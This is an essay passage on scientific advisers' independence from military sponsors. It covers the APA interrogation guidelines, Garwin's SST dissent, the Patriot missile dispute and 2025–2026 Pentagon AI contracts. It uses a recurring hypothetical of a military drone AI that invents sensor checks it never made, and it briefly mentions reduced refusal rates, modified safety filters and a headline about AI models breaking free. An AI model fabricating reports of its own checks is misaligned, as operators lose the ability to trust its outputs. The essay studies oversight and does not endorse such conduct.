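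Behnke wrote nearly all the emails that Moorehead-Slaughter sent to the group under her own name. He invited members, through her, to suggest observers. Two members backed Russ Newman within about half an hour, and he soon became an observer. Newman ran the association's most influential department and was married to Dunivin. Nobody acted on a suggestion to invite the American Medical Association's ethicist.

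### Three days of drafting

The task force met from June 24 to 26, 2005, and during the meeting Behnke drafted its report, which contained 12 guidelines. The guidelines allowed psychologists to advise interrogators as long as they had no part in torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Psychologists were also supposed to try to keep interrogation methods "safe, legal, ethical and effective".

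That phrase came from a draft Army policy that Banks and Dunivin had written. The government's own lawyers decided what was "legal", and an instruction to be ethical doesn't help a psychologist who consults a guideline to find out what is ethical. Banks himself thought the phrase allowed stress positions and sleep deprivation in some circumstances. The ban on torture was not much clearer, because the administration defined torture narrowly, as association officials knew.

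The three voting members from outside the Pentagon tried to add a firmer standard. Michael Wessells, a Columbia University professor who worked with children in war zones, wanted to define abuse by the Geneva Conventions, the treaties on the treatment of prisoners and civilians in war. The Pentagon's psychologists answered that they couldn't commit to more than US law required. That may have constrained government employees, but it did not bind the association. Koocher, the association's president-elect, also opposed the idea and called international law a distraction.

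Wessells then asked for limits on particular techniques. Behnke's draft contained a weak one, which barred psychologists from advising on techniques that would cause psychological distress unless there was a clear, legitimate purpose, such as preventing violence. Banks wrote out a replacement by hand, and the task force accepted it. His version required psychologists only to bear in mind that a prisoner might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful, so they could still recommend keeping a prisoner awake for three days.

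The members' views did not divide entirely by employer. Bryce Lefever, a Navy psychologist, also wanted the report to specify when a psychologist could inflict pain or distress, though he disagreed sharply with Wessells about where the limits should be. He stopped pushing once he saw that the association's leaders would not insist on specific limits, and he later called the outcome a failure of leadership.

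All three outsiders eventually went along with the report. Behnke had promised them a casebook of specific examples within four to six months, and they later described intense pressure from the larger group. Less than a week after the meeting, the association's board adopted the guidelines in an emergency session, and the association announced that it had set "strict ethical boundaries". The outsiders' approval gave the report a credibility that six Pentagon psychologists could not have given it alone, and for years the association's leaders cited it as evidence that a diverse panel had agreed. Wessells resigned in early 2006 after learning that nobody had worked on the casebook, which the association later abandoned. The three accept that a formal dissent might have made a difference.

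### How officials kept the rules loose

Opponents next tried to change the policy through the Council of Representatives, the association's legislature. Over the following three years, Behnke regularly asked Banks to clear the association's positions, public statements and strategy. Association and Pentagon officials secretly worked together to defeat resolutions that would have barred psychologists from interrogations at Guantanamo and other American prisons abroad. During this period Behnke also became a Pentagon contractor and helped train psychologists for interrogation work. In 2008 members bypassed their leaders by petitioning for a vote. About 59 percent of those who voted backed a ban on working at sites that held people in violation of international law or the US Constitution, except on behalf of the prisoners or an independent group.

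### What the Pentagon had to offer

Hoffman and colleagues believed that the officials' main motive was to "curry favor" with the Pentagon. The Pentagon was one of the largest employers of psychologists and gave the profession many millions of dollars in grants and contracts. It had also run an experimental program that trained psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs, which physicians normally prescribe. In 2005 it was deciding how psychologists and psychiatrists could take part in intelligence work, and the association did not want psychologists to lose the lead role. The association also wanted a quick public statement to end months of bad press.

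Most of these benefits would go to the profession, not to the officials personally. An adviser who owns shares in a drone company can hardly miss her conflict of interest, but an official who thinks he is protecting thousands of colleagues' jobs can more easily see the same kind of dependence as part of his duty.

Newman's conflict of interest was personal and much easier to see. He joined board and staff discussions about the task force and spoke forcefully at its meeting, although the result would directly affect his wife's work. A staff member named Mumford tried unsuccessfully to raise the problem. The association's president, its ethics director and several other senior officials knew about the marriage, but none disclosed the conflict or excluded Newman.

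Association officials also avoided learning what interrogators were doing. They had strong reasons to suspect abuse and good contacts at the CIA, but they didn't ask. They accepted assurances from the Pentagon officials they were trying to please. Zingales describes researchers who similarly don't look for damaging results, but in the association's case investigators found evidence that officials had chosen not to look.

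Some of the association's weakness dated from before the war. In the 1990s its leaders decided that their ethics program was too hard on psychologists. When Behnke arrived in 2000, his job was to educate members more and punish them less, and disciplinary cases fell sharply. The ethics office saw its role as supporting psychologists, so it was unlikely to resist when an important group of them wanted freedom to work.

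The investigators also rejected several of the critics' accusations. They found no evidence that association officials knew of a program of "enhanced" interrogation, or that ties to the CIA affected the task force. Critics had linked the interrogations to a 2002 change in the ethics code that let psychologists obey a law or an order even when it conflicted with the code. The investigators concluded that the association had made the meaningful revisions before September 11, for other reasons.

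Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires evidence of deliberate action, and the emails are evidence of that kind. It is less certain that the association shifted away from the public interest, because it had been close to the military for decades. But it had once been willing to annoy the Pentagon over a principle, refusing its advertisements from 1991 until 2004 because the military discriminated against gay and lesbian people. The standard also fits a campaign by a sponsor better than it fits an eager partner, and association officials took much of the initiative themselves.

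### Why did psychiatrists and physicians refuse?

In May 2006 the American Psychiatric Association said that psychiatrists should not take part directly in interrogations. They could not be in the room, suggest questions or advise on techniques for a particular prisoner. The American Medical Association adopted similar limits for physicians the next month. Both still allowed their members to give interrogators general training.

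The physicians' and psychiatrists' associations also had members in uniform and faced the same government during the same wars, so an American professional body could evidently refuse. It is much harder to show that the psychologists' association acted differently because of its ties to the Pentagon. Psychiatrists are physicians, so the two refusals were not really independent, and the comparison is between only two professions. Physicians treat patients and have a long tradition of avoiding harm to them, while many psychologists do research or advise courts and police forces and never treat anyone. The physicians and psychiatrists also decided a year later, when they could see the psychologists' association being criticized for its choice.

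Psychiatrists may also have had less to lose. Psychologists were trying to win a role that psychiatrists might otherwise fill. Psychiatrists also didn't need to be offered the right to prescribe drugs, because they already had it. The emails are better evidence than the comparison with psychiatrists, because they record association officials discussing how to please the Pentagon while settling the policy.

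In June 2006, Pentagon officials said they would try to use psychologists instead of psychiatrists to advise interrogators. The psychiatrists had kept their members out of the interrogation room, so the work went to psychologists, whose profession had looser rules. American Psychological Association officials had already celebrated a Pentagon policy that gave psychologists a prominent role, according to Hoffman and colleagues.

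### The dispute over the review

Banks, Dunivin, Newman and Larry James, an Army colonel who had served on the task force, published a long reply to Hoffman's review in October 2015. It appears in *The Hoffman Report*, a collection of responses from the Society for Military Psychology, the association's division for military psychologists. The four called the review a "prosecutorial brief" built on guesswork. Their most serious charge was that Hoffman had left out very restrictive Pentagon guidelines that governed military interrogations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantanamo at the time.

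If they are right, an association that merely copied the Pentagon's rules could still have protected prisoners. Hoffman and his team described the Pentagon's guidance differently, as general principles that did not prohibit stress positions or sleep deprivation. The disagreement matters a great deal for whether the association's guidelines left room for abuse, but less for whether the association was independent. Even strict rules would not explain why association officials cleared their statements with an Army psychologist while telling members that they had reached their own judgment.

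The Society for Military Psychology set up its own task force, which questioned the accuracy and completeness of Hoffman's review. The review had cost almost $5 million. In 2016 the association rehired Hoffman to consider whether particular Pentagon policies changed his conclusions. He would have been checking his own work, and former chairs of the association's ethics committee warned of a conflict of interest.

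Behnke and the four people who wrote the reply also sued Hoffman, his law firm and the association for defamation. An Ohio judge ruled that he lacked jurisdiction, and they filed again in Washington in August 2017, according to The Psychology Times' *Hoffman Report Defamation Suit Continues in Washington DC* (2018). The trial court dismissed the claims of the three retired military psychologists, Banks, Dunivin and James, under a local law meant to stop lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues. The three appealed, arguing in part that the city had no power to pass the law. In November 2025 the full District of Columbia Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the law, according to Zuckerman Spaeder's *D.C. High Court Upholds the District's Anti-SLAPP Act*.

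The psychologists still won their appeal on May 15, 2026, when a panel of the same court reversed the dismissal and sent the case back so that the parties could gather evidence. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which supports the defendants, complained in a brief that the judges had asked only whether a juror could read a March 2005 guidance document for psychologists as contradicting the review. This seems to be part of the same argument about what the Pentagon's rules said. The panel did not decide whether anything in the review is false, or whether the three psychologists were public officials. If they were, they would have to prove that Hoffman knew his statements were false or seriously doubted them. The defendants have asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the timeline in the Reporters Committee's *Banks v. Hoffman* (2023).

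### The 2015 ban

On August 7, 2015, about a month after the lawyers finished their review, the Council of Representatives voted 157 to 1 to prohibit psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. The ban also kept military psychologists from treating prisoners at places such as Guantanamo. The review was probably much of the reason the vote was so lopsided, though a Senate committee had also published its findings on the CIA's interrogations eight months earlier.

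At the end of 2015, the New York Times reported that the general responsible for Guantanamo had withdrawn psychologists from much of their work with prisoners there because of the association's new ban. In January 2016, the Pentagon wrote to ask the association to consider several objections. The association also proposed changing its ethics code so that it could enforce the ban. In 2018, its council rejected a proposal to let military psychologists treat prisoners at sites like Guantanamo again.

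Supporters of psychologists' involvement argued that prisoners were safer with a psychologist present. Banks and Behnke told the investigators that psychologists could notice when an interrogator was becoming too aggressive and stop him. Hoffman and colleagues accepted that this could be a useful job, but they doubted that anyone could do it properly while also helping the interrogator get results. The psychologist would have to work with the same interrogator again, and without clear rules could cite only his own opinion that a technique had gone too far.

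### How far does the comparison with AI safety go?

The drone researcher could have a similar double role if the program office asked her both to report faults and to help get the system ready by spring. Without an agreed limit on false sensor reports, she could object only that they had become too frequent. If the Pentagon asked a panel to write standards for such systems, she would want to know who chose its members and whether the standards defined "reliable" by an error rate.

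A state board can take away a psychologist's license, and many boards use the association's ethics code or something close to it. Banks, Dunivin and their colleagues worried that their profession would call their work unethical, so they had a strong reason to influence its rules. The link between licensing and the ethics code also explains why a vote by a private association could change what happened at Guantanamo.

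Nobody licenses AI safety researchers, and no professional body can enforce a code on them. If a group of them barred its members from helping to field a certain weapon, the Pentagon could hire engineers from outside the group. The Pentagon therefore has less to gain from influencing any one organization. Researchers who resist pressure also have less protection, because they can't tell a program manager that they would lose their license for complying. Any capture of the field would probably happen separately in companies, universities and research centers, with no official task force whose emails an investigator could later read.

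If AI safety researchers lost their independence in a similar way, it would also be harder to agree on what had gone wrong. Critics of the American Psychological Association could point to the Geneva Conventions and an existing ban on torture, but no treaty specifies how often a military AI system may report a sensor check it never made. A rate that is acceptable in a system that sorts old footage could be disastrous in one that helps choose targets.

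## Can insiders dissent, and what does it cost them?

A safety researcher with no professional body behind her has to decide what to do when her sponsor would rather ignore a fault. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organization can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so gives them more reason to complain. But Hirschman thought voice works better when the organization's leaders believe the critic might leave, so a researcher who is unwilling to lose her access is easier to ignore.

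A researcher could also criticize the program in public and try to keep her position, but officials tend to treat that as leaving. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, who studied scientists advising the US government, wrote in *The Advisor's Dilemma* (1974) that officials expected advisers to accept a final decision quietly or "get off the team".

### The case for staying inside

The best argument for working inside a defense institution is that insiders see the facts, talk to the people who decide, and can stop errors that outsiders never learn about. The President's Science Advisory Committee, which Dwight Eisenhower set up in 1957 after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, gave scientists this access. Its 18 members held high-level clearances and met for two days a month.

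Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, served two terms on the committee. In *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*, Garwin (2012) recalled that every year one of its panels sent the president a Top Secret assessment of the Army's latest missile defense plan, explaining how an enemy could trick, overwhelm or destroy the system. Eisenhower and Kennedy declined to build such a system after hearing from their science advisers. Another panel studied biological weapons before Richard Nixon renounced them, though Garwin considers its work a small part of what led to that decision. Nixon also renounced toxins after the panel asked how the government should treat them.

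Access did not guarantee that anyone would listen. Chester Cooper worked on Vietnam for the White House while three of the committee's panels were studying the war, but he learned that the committee existed only after he had left for a research institute.

JASON, a group of cleared academic advisers, had more success at being heard. In the summer of 1966 its scientists concluded in a secret report that bombing North Vietnam was ineffective. According to Primack and von Hippel, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara attached these conclusions to a memo that opposed more bombing, but failed to persuade President Lyndon Johnson. The scientists had also endorsed a barrier of electronic sensors, which they thought would cut enemy supplies better than bombing. The military built part of the barrier and kept bombing. One of the study's leaders, who told Primack and von Hippel "I was a dupe," was so bitter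 that he resigned from all his government advisory posts.

JASON's scientists had the facts and persuaded the defense secretary, which few outsiders could have done, but they could not control which half of their advice the government followed.

### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States went deeper into the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked why officials with doubts had done so little to stop it. Part of his answer was the "effectiveness" trap. Officials prize a reputation for being effective and lose it if they fight the prevailing policy too often, so they give way on today's issue to keep their influence on later ones. Thomson saw even rich and famous men with secure places in history keep quiet for this reason, so the trap also affects people who don't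 need the salary.

This reasoning can justify silence indefinitely. Suppose the drone researcher thinks that telling Congress about the sensor fault would prevent 30 units of harm. She values her future influence in the program at 100 units, because it would let her stop later faults, and she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that speaking would end it. The expected loss of 50 exceeds the 30 units of harm prevented, so she waits. A year later she finds another fault worth 30. Her future influence still looks worth 100, so she waits again, and she will keep waiting as long as her estimates stay the same.

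Her figure of 100 is too high because it includes faults that she would stop by speaking up, which she would never do under her own rule. If she only ever advises quietly, her influence is worth whatever quiet advice achieves. If that is 20 units, the expected loss is 10, and she should have spoken up about the first fault.

Primack and von Hippel thought that advisers often make this mistake. They wrote that people in politics may have to cut their hopes tenfold once they are in a fight and see how hard it is to accomplish anything. An adviser deciding whether to speak out compares a realistic estimate of what she can do now with a hopeful estimate of what she could do later.

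Waiting can still be right if faults differ a lot in size. If a fault worth 200 units will probably turn up next year, an insider has good reason to save her influence for it. But she would have to recognize it when it came, and Hirschman described why that is difficult. As an organization's conduct gets worse, a loyal member has more reason to leave, but she also believes she prevents more harm by staying.

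Officials can let a doubter stay and speak without changing course. Thomson called this the "domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to question the war, his colleagues made him their official devil's advocate and asked him from time to time for his objections. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right. The others felt that they had given his side a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Hirschman, discussing Thomson's article, added that a critic is easy to discount when people can predict his objections.

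Thomson accepted that things might have gone wrong faster without Ball, though nobody can test that. He also admitted that he had enjoyed being called his boss's "favorite dove". The White House had doubters like him do much of the work of calming the war's critics, because they understood the objections. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. Similarly, a safety researcher who regularly objects in meetings could find that her main job is to assure Congress that a safety researcher was present.

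He also noticed how long a punishment can deter people. Senate committees publicly attacked diplomats who had reported frankly from China during World War II. Some 20 years after those reports, American officials in Saigon still remembered the attacks and wrote less candidly about the strengths of the Viet Cong, the Communist insurgents.

Thomson published his article about two years after leaving the government for Harvard, where he was an assistant professor, according to the Overseas Press Club of America. He too criticized the war publicly only when he had little influence left to protect. His account is partly an explanation of his own silence, so it might overstate the pressure.

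### Agreement or capture at Livermore?

The officials in Thomson's account still had doubts but hid them, whereas a newcomer to a weapons laboratory might lose her doubts or never have any. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson examined this in *Nuclear Rites* (1996), his study of nuclear weapons designers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Gusterson had been an antinuclear activist and became curious about the scientists after debating one and liking him, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). He spent at least two years among them in the late 1980s. He couldn't watch their secret work without a clearance, so he relied on interviews and on observing life in the town.

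Yee's (1998) review of Gusterson's book, *Nuclear Rites*, describes getting a clearance as a rite of passage for newcomers. Gusterson found that daily secrecy set the scientists apart as a privileged and somewhat isolated elite. It also taught them loyalty to the group and gave them a feeling of being watched, which some internalized. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets* reproduces this passage, in which Gusterson adds that the laboratory applied its rules unevenly and that individuals interpreted them very differently. Newcomers also picked up the laboratory's outlook from job interviews, nuclear tests, church and shared jokes, according to Stanford Magazine's *Leland's Journal*.

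Many of the scientists seem to have thought about their work and approved of it, so cultural capture may not explain their views, even though Kwak's channels of identity, status and relationships were all present. The book's publisher, the University of California Press, describes many of them as deeply convinced that their work was moral, and a number as liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. MIT News reports that three-quarters were active Christians, and that some suffered greatly when local churches attacked the laboratory in the 1980s. People who keep a belief while their own church attacks it probably didn't adopt it just to fit in at work.

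Donald King, a former administrator at the laboratory, believed that most employees had come because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never thought much about the morality of the job. But King had quit and joined the antinuclear movement, and the Los Alamos Study Group, which reproduces his remark, campaigns for disarmament.

Gusterson's method could not show whether the laboratory changed its scientists' views. Most people who found weapons work repugnant never applied, and some who changed their minds left, so the scientists he met would have largely agreed with the laboratory even if working there had persuaded nobody. To measure the laboratory's effect, someone would have to ask recruits for their views on their first day and again five years later, and do the same with similar physicists who took other jobs.

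Even if the laboratory's scientists came to believe completely in its purpose, they might still have kept their technical judgment. For example, a physicist who is certain that nuclear weapons keep the peace may be the harshest critic of a warhead that might not work.

### Richard Garwin and the supersonic transport

Garwin shared the government's aims for most of his career, but he testified against one of its largest projects, the supersonic transport (SST), while he was a presidential adviser. Although the Air Force was among its early supporters, the SST was a civilian airliner, meant to fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. Kennedy committed federal money to it in 1963 and set limits on its weight, noise and sonic boom. By 1969 the design had grown from 350,000 pounds to 750,000, and the expected boom was well over his limit, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (1974), another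 chapter by Primack and von Hippel.

Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office that year. A committee of senior officials reported mostly unfavorable findings. Garwin led the other review, in which a panel of outside experts recommended that the government cancel the development contracts and stop supporting the prototype. In September 1969 Nixon announced that he would go ahead anyway, and the White House kept Garwin's report secret.

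Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, later mentioned the report in public, and several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He described how the government had relaxed the aircraft's specifications each time Boeing failed to meet them. He also said that one SST at an airport would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Anyone could check this by comparing two published figures, the SST's noise level of 125 decibels (on a scale adjusted for human hearing) and the limit of 108 for new jumbo jets. Every 10 decibels is a tenfold increase in sound power, so the 17-decibel gap is a factor of about 50 (10^1.7 ≈ 50). Garwin then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited supporters of the aircraft in Congress.

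DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, chose loyalty to the president over public dissent. In March 1969 he had advised that the government should not subsidize an aircraft with neither commercial appeal nor public acceptance. A year later he told a senator that he now shared the president's faith that American industry could solve the problems. "I am a soldier," he explained to a congressman. By September 1970 Nixon had replaced him with Edward David, so his public loyalty had gained him only a few more months of influence.

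The Senate voted against the SST in December 1970, by 52 to 41, and Congress ended the program the following year. Garwin deserves only part of the credit, because the economy was weak and environmental groups had made the aircraft an election issue. Primack and von Hippel thought William Shurcliff was perhaps the most effective scientist in the campaign. Shurcliff had never worked on the project. He ran a league of some 4,000 members in his spare time and used only public information. Newspapers across the country printed his maps of where people would hear the sonic boom. Garwin's inside experience drew attention to his views, but Congress could have learned most of what it needed from someone like Shurcliff.

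The public still could not read Garwin's report. The director of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. A trial court ruled that the White House science office was not an agency covered by the law, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in April 1971. David released the report in August, before the trial court could decide whether any exemption applied. In a letter reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971), he said he wanted to dispel the impression that the government was hiding facts. Congress had already canceled the aircraft, so the report came out too late to affect any vote.

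### Why did Nixon abolish the committee?

The members of the President's Science Advisory Committee learned at their last meeting, in the fall of 1972, that Nixon was abolishing it. He announced the change on January 26, 1973. People have often said that he abolished the committee to punish its scientists for testifying against him.

Garwin, who was involved, is more cautious. He wrote in 2012 that the committee's conflict with supporters of missile defense "probably contributed", and said in a later talk, *My Seven Decades of Science Advising* (2022), that the SST report "may have contributed". Committee members had asked whether they should resign before testifying on missile defense. DuBridge took the question to Nixon and reported back that they should stay, because Congress ought to hear their personal views. Garwin thinks other White House staff were unhappy with the result.

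Guyford Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation and took over some of the science adviser's duties, had no doubt that public dissent was an immediate reason for the abolition. But in *Tumult*, a chapter of his memoirs, Stever (2002) called it "simplistic" to blame the missile defense fight alone. Under Eisenhower, the science advisers had been almost the only experts on national security in the White House. Kennedy then greatly enlarged the National Security Council staff, which took over much of that work. The scientists moved on to subjects such as food and the environment, where clear answers were harder to give. The Vietnam War made things worse, and Johnson was losing confidence in his science advisers before Nixon took office. The historian Zuoyue Wang, in *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008), also treats the abolition as part of a longer estrangement.

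William Baker, the new president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who chaired a council of scientists and engineers that supported Nixon, gave a more flattering reason for the decision. He told a press conference that the White House science office had done its job so well that Nixon felt government agencies could now coordinate their own research, according to Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* (1973). The Federation of American Scientists thought the real reason was that the committee's scientists had been "calling the shots as they see them". Nixon may also have wanted a smaller staff, since the same plan abolished two other White House bodies. But he cared a great deal about the SST. *The Space Shuttle Decision* quotes his aide John Ehrlichman as saying that Nixon "died very hard" on it.

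Dissent was therefore probably only part of the reason the committee ended. Keeping quiet in public might not have saved it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, received its criticism of missile defense in secret reports and wrote on an aide's memo, "We must get PSAC out of strategy."

Garwin lost surprisingly little. In August 1971, after he helped to defeat the SST, he and the physicist Sidney Drell secretly briefed Kissinger on a new kind of spy satellite, and Kissinger approved it the next month. Russell Train, who led the White House environmental council, had also warned Congress about the SST, and Nixon later put him in charge of the Environmental Protection Agency. By the logic of the effectiveness trap, both men should have expected worse. Most of the harm fell on the committee, including members who had never testified, so a researcher who wants to be fair to her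 colleagues also has to consider how her dissent could affect them.

JASON nearly met a similar end in 2019, when the Pentagon told MITRE, which managed the group, that it would not renew the contract through which government agencies paid for JASON's studies. The Pentagon said it needed fewer studies and the change made economic sense. No public evidence shows that an unwelcome report caused the decision. Members of Congress objected, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, stepped in with its own contract. JASON survived because a second agency wanted its advice, whereas the president's committee had only one client.

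### Theodore Postol and the Patriot missile

Some experts have challenged the military from outside. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Army fired Patriot missiles, made by Raytheon, at Iraqi Scud missiles over Saudi Arabia and Israel. President George H. W. Bush told the company's workers that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed such claims in the journal *International Security* the following winter.

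Postol had been a Pentagon adviser, but he made his case without the Army's records. He and his colleague George Lewis studied news footage of the engagements. They saw many apparent misses, and Scud warheads that went on to explode on the ground, but no clear case of a Patriot destroying a warhead.

Raytheon and other defenders of the Patriot answered that news cameras were too slow for this. If two missiles approach each other at 3 kilometers a second, they get 100 meters closer between frames on a camera that takes 30 frames a second. Postol and Lewis replied that viewers didn't need to see the moment of closest approach if they could see the warhead explode on the ground afterward. But the footage could not show why a Patriot had missed, and it did not cover every engagement.

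By April 1992 the Army had lowered its claims for the Patriot to a success rate of more than 70 percent against Scuds in Saudi Arabia and more than 40 percent in Israel. An Army general told Congress that "intercepted" had meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths. Later that year GAO found that only about 9 percent of engagements had the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead. It also concluded that nobody had the data to say how well the Patriot had performed. Postol had therefore shown that the official claims lacked support, but not what the true success rate was.

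Pentagon security investigators also told Postol that his article contained classified information, though he said he had used only public sources. They could pressure him because he had signed secrecy agreements in his earlier work. They could not have pressured Shurcliff in this way.

### What the dissenters had in common

Most of these people had an income that the officials they criticized did not control. Postol was a professor at a leading university. Shurcliff worked at a physics laboratory and campaigned in the evenings. Garwin had a 1952 agreement with IBM that let him spend a third of his time advising the government, and he called it essential to his public work. At first he told IBM what he was doing only afterward and in general terms. Once he began to testify in Congress, he showed the company his drafts on the day he testified. He also worked on many problems at once, so if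 one project stalled he could turn to another.

Reputation also helped, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. Laurence Moss, a young engineer on the staff of the National Academy of Engineering, organized a national coalition against the supersonic transport (SST) and testified against it. Oppenheimer was far more famous than Moss and still lost his clearance. According to Murphy's (2002) review of Ellsberg's memoir, *Secrets*, Ellsberg first tried to oppose the Vietnam War from inside the government, and he leaked the Pentagon Papers only after meeting people who were willing to go to prison for opposing the war.

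These are only the cases that people remember, so they may exaggerate how much a secure job matters. Suppose 100 experts publicly criticize a program, 40 with secure jobs and 60 without. If 60 percent of the first group but only 10 percent of the second can keep going long enough to be written about, the record will include 24 critics with secure jobs and six without. Secure jobs would then be held by 80 percent of known dissenters, but by only 40 percent of everyone who spoke out.

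Critics who turned out to be right are also more likely to be remembered. Primack and von Hippel knew of no case in which an adviser had sought publicity over an unfounded fear, but a false alarm that drew little attention would have left little for them to find. Successful dissent inside an institution is even harder to find. If the drone researcher persuades the program office to fix the sensor fault before spring, the only record may be a line in a secret test report that a historian would have no reason to look for.

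## What is known about AI safety researchers who work with the Pentagon?

AI safety researchers who work with the Pentagon have so far left far fewer records than the scientists who challenged missile defense and the supersonic transport, who left memoirs, testimony and reports that were eventually released. Most of the evidence concerns the companies that employ the AI researchers, and consists of redacted contracts, company statements and the accounts of people who quit. It shows fairly well what the companies agreed to and who objected, but very little about the researchers who hold clearances and work closest to military systems.

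### What the AI companies agreed to do

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025). The terms stayed mostly secret until September 2026, when the news site The Intercept published more than 400 pages of documents, heavily redacted in places, that it had obtained through a lawsuit. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The Pentagon now runs tools based on those prototypes on its classified networks.

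One clause asks for something close to safety research. According to a summary by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to help the Pentagon anticipate the dangers of the next AI models. Anyone who does this work for an AI company has a conflict of interest, because her employer sells the kind of product whose dangers she is predicting. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made the same objection and called for independent assessments. But a company's staff may know things about its next model that no outsider can, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask them, provided it also asks people outside the company.

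Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the documents also include a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making explosives. A military customer can reasonably want fewer refusals, since a model that won't discuss explosives is of little use in planning ammunition deliveries. But refusals are also one way a company enforces its own limits, so employees who reduce them for a customer weaken one of their employer's safeguards.

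OpenAI denies that it agreed to this. Its spokesman said the document was an early Pentagon draft and that the final contract omits the phrase. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard his answer while the Pentagon investigated. Without the signed text, outsiders can't tell whether the final contract includes the phrase.

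Google signed an agreement for classified work in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google had affirmed it could not veto uses and had committed to modify its safety filters at the government's request.

### Could company staff on site stop anything?

OpenAI plans to have some of its own staff monitor how its models behave where the military uses them. This could fix a serious weakness in agreements with the Pentagon. Classified networks aren't connected to a company's ordinary servers, so the researchers who know a model best usually can't see what it does there.

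The value of the plan depends a good deal on whom OpenAI sends. An engineer responsible for keeping the model running and the customer satisfied will notice different things from a safety researcher looking for fabricated sensor checks. Either one would presumably get her salary from OpenAI and her clearance from the government, and would usually want the deployment to go well.

She probably could not stop a particular military use. Gold reports in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in March 2026 that the company can't weigh in on individual uses of its technology. She might still be able to get a faulty model fixed. If she saw the drone system invent a sensor check, she could tell the unit's commander and cleared colleagues at OpenAI, but the commander could keep using the summaries while her colleagues worked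 on a fix. She would also need the Pentagon's permission to describe the fault publicly.

Some of the safeguards may be secret. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that the companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. Secrecy can prevent an enemy from getting around a safeguard, but independent researchers then can't find out whether the safeguard works.

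### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic set two limits on military use of its models: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It accepted much other military work. The blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the company had no objection to the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and that in early 2026 its model was still the only one deployed on classified networks.

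The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for all lawful purposes. In its AI strategy of January 2026, it said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in CNAS's *Off Target*, 2026). An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its operators intend. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, which is that the elected president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do, rather than Anthropic's unelected executives. A commander also can't plan an operation around a tool whose supplier might object halfway through.

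Anthropic's supporters thought that "lawful" was too weak a limit. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) argued that Congress had written the surveillance laws without AI in mind, so the government could legally analyze data about Americans on a scale Congress never considered. He also pointed out that the Pentagon had claimed its own deadly attacks on boats off Venezuela were legal. If the Pentagon judges the lawfulness of its own conduct, a contract that forbids only unlawful uses adds little protection.

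Accounts differ on who was trying to change the existing contract. Turner and thezvi say the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept broader terms than it had originally signed. Mint, which carried a Wall Street Journal report, said Anthropic was renegotiating its contract to add new safeguards. Both could be true, since the Pentagon wanted to extend the 2025 agreements to more classified work and either side might have proposed new terms for that.

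The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday, February 27, to accept its terms, and Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered government departments to stop working with the company. The Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a designation previously reserved for companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei, according to Business Standard. Turner recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first claimed military contractors would have to stop using Anthropic's products even in work unrelated to the Pentagon, but later backed down. Anthropic maintained that the designation applied only to contractors' work for the department.

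Anthropic sued on March 9. Thirty-seven employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting their competitor, and Microsoft also filed one. Judge Lin later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning the government had punished the company for its speech. In May, Fortune reported that Anthropic was still challenging the designation in court.

The judge's comment will reassure companies more than individual researchers. A company that loses business after criticizing the government can ask a court whether the government acted out of revenge, but a researcher who loses her clearance after making the same criticism can expect far less help from the courts.

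### What could other companies learn from the penalty?

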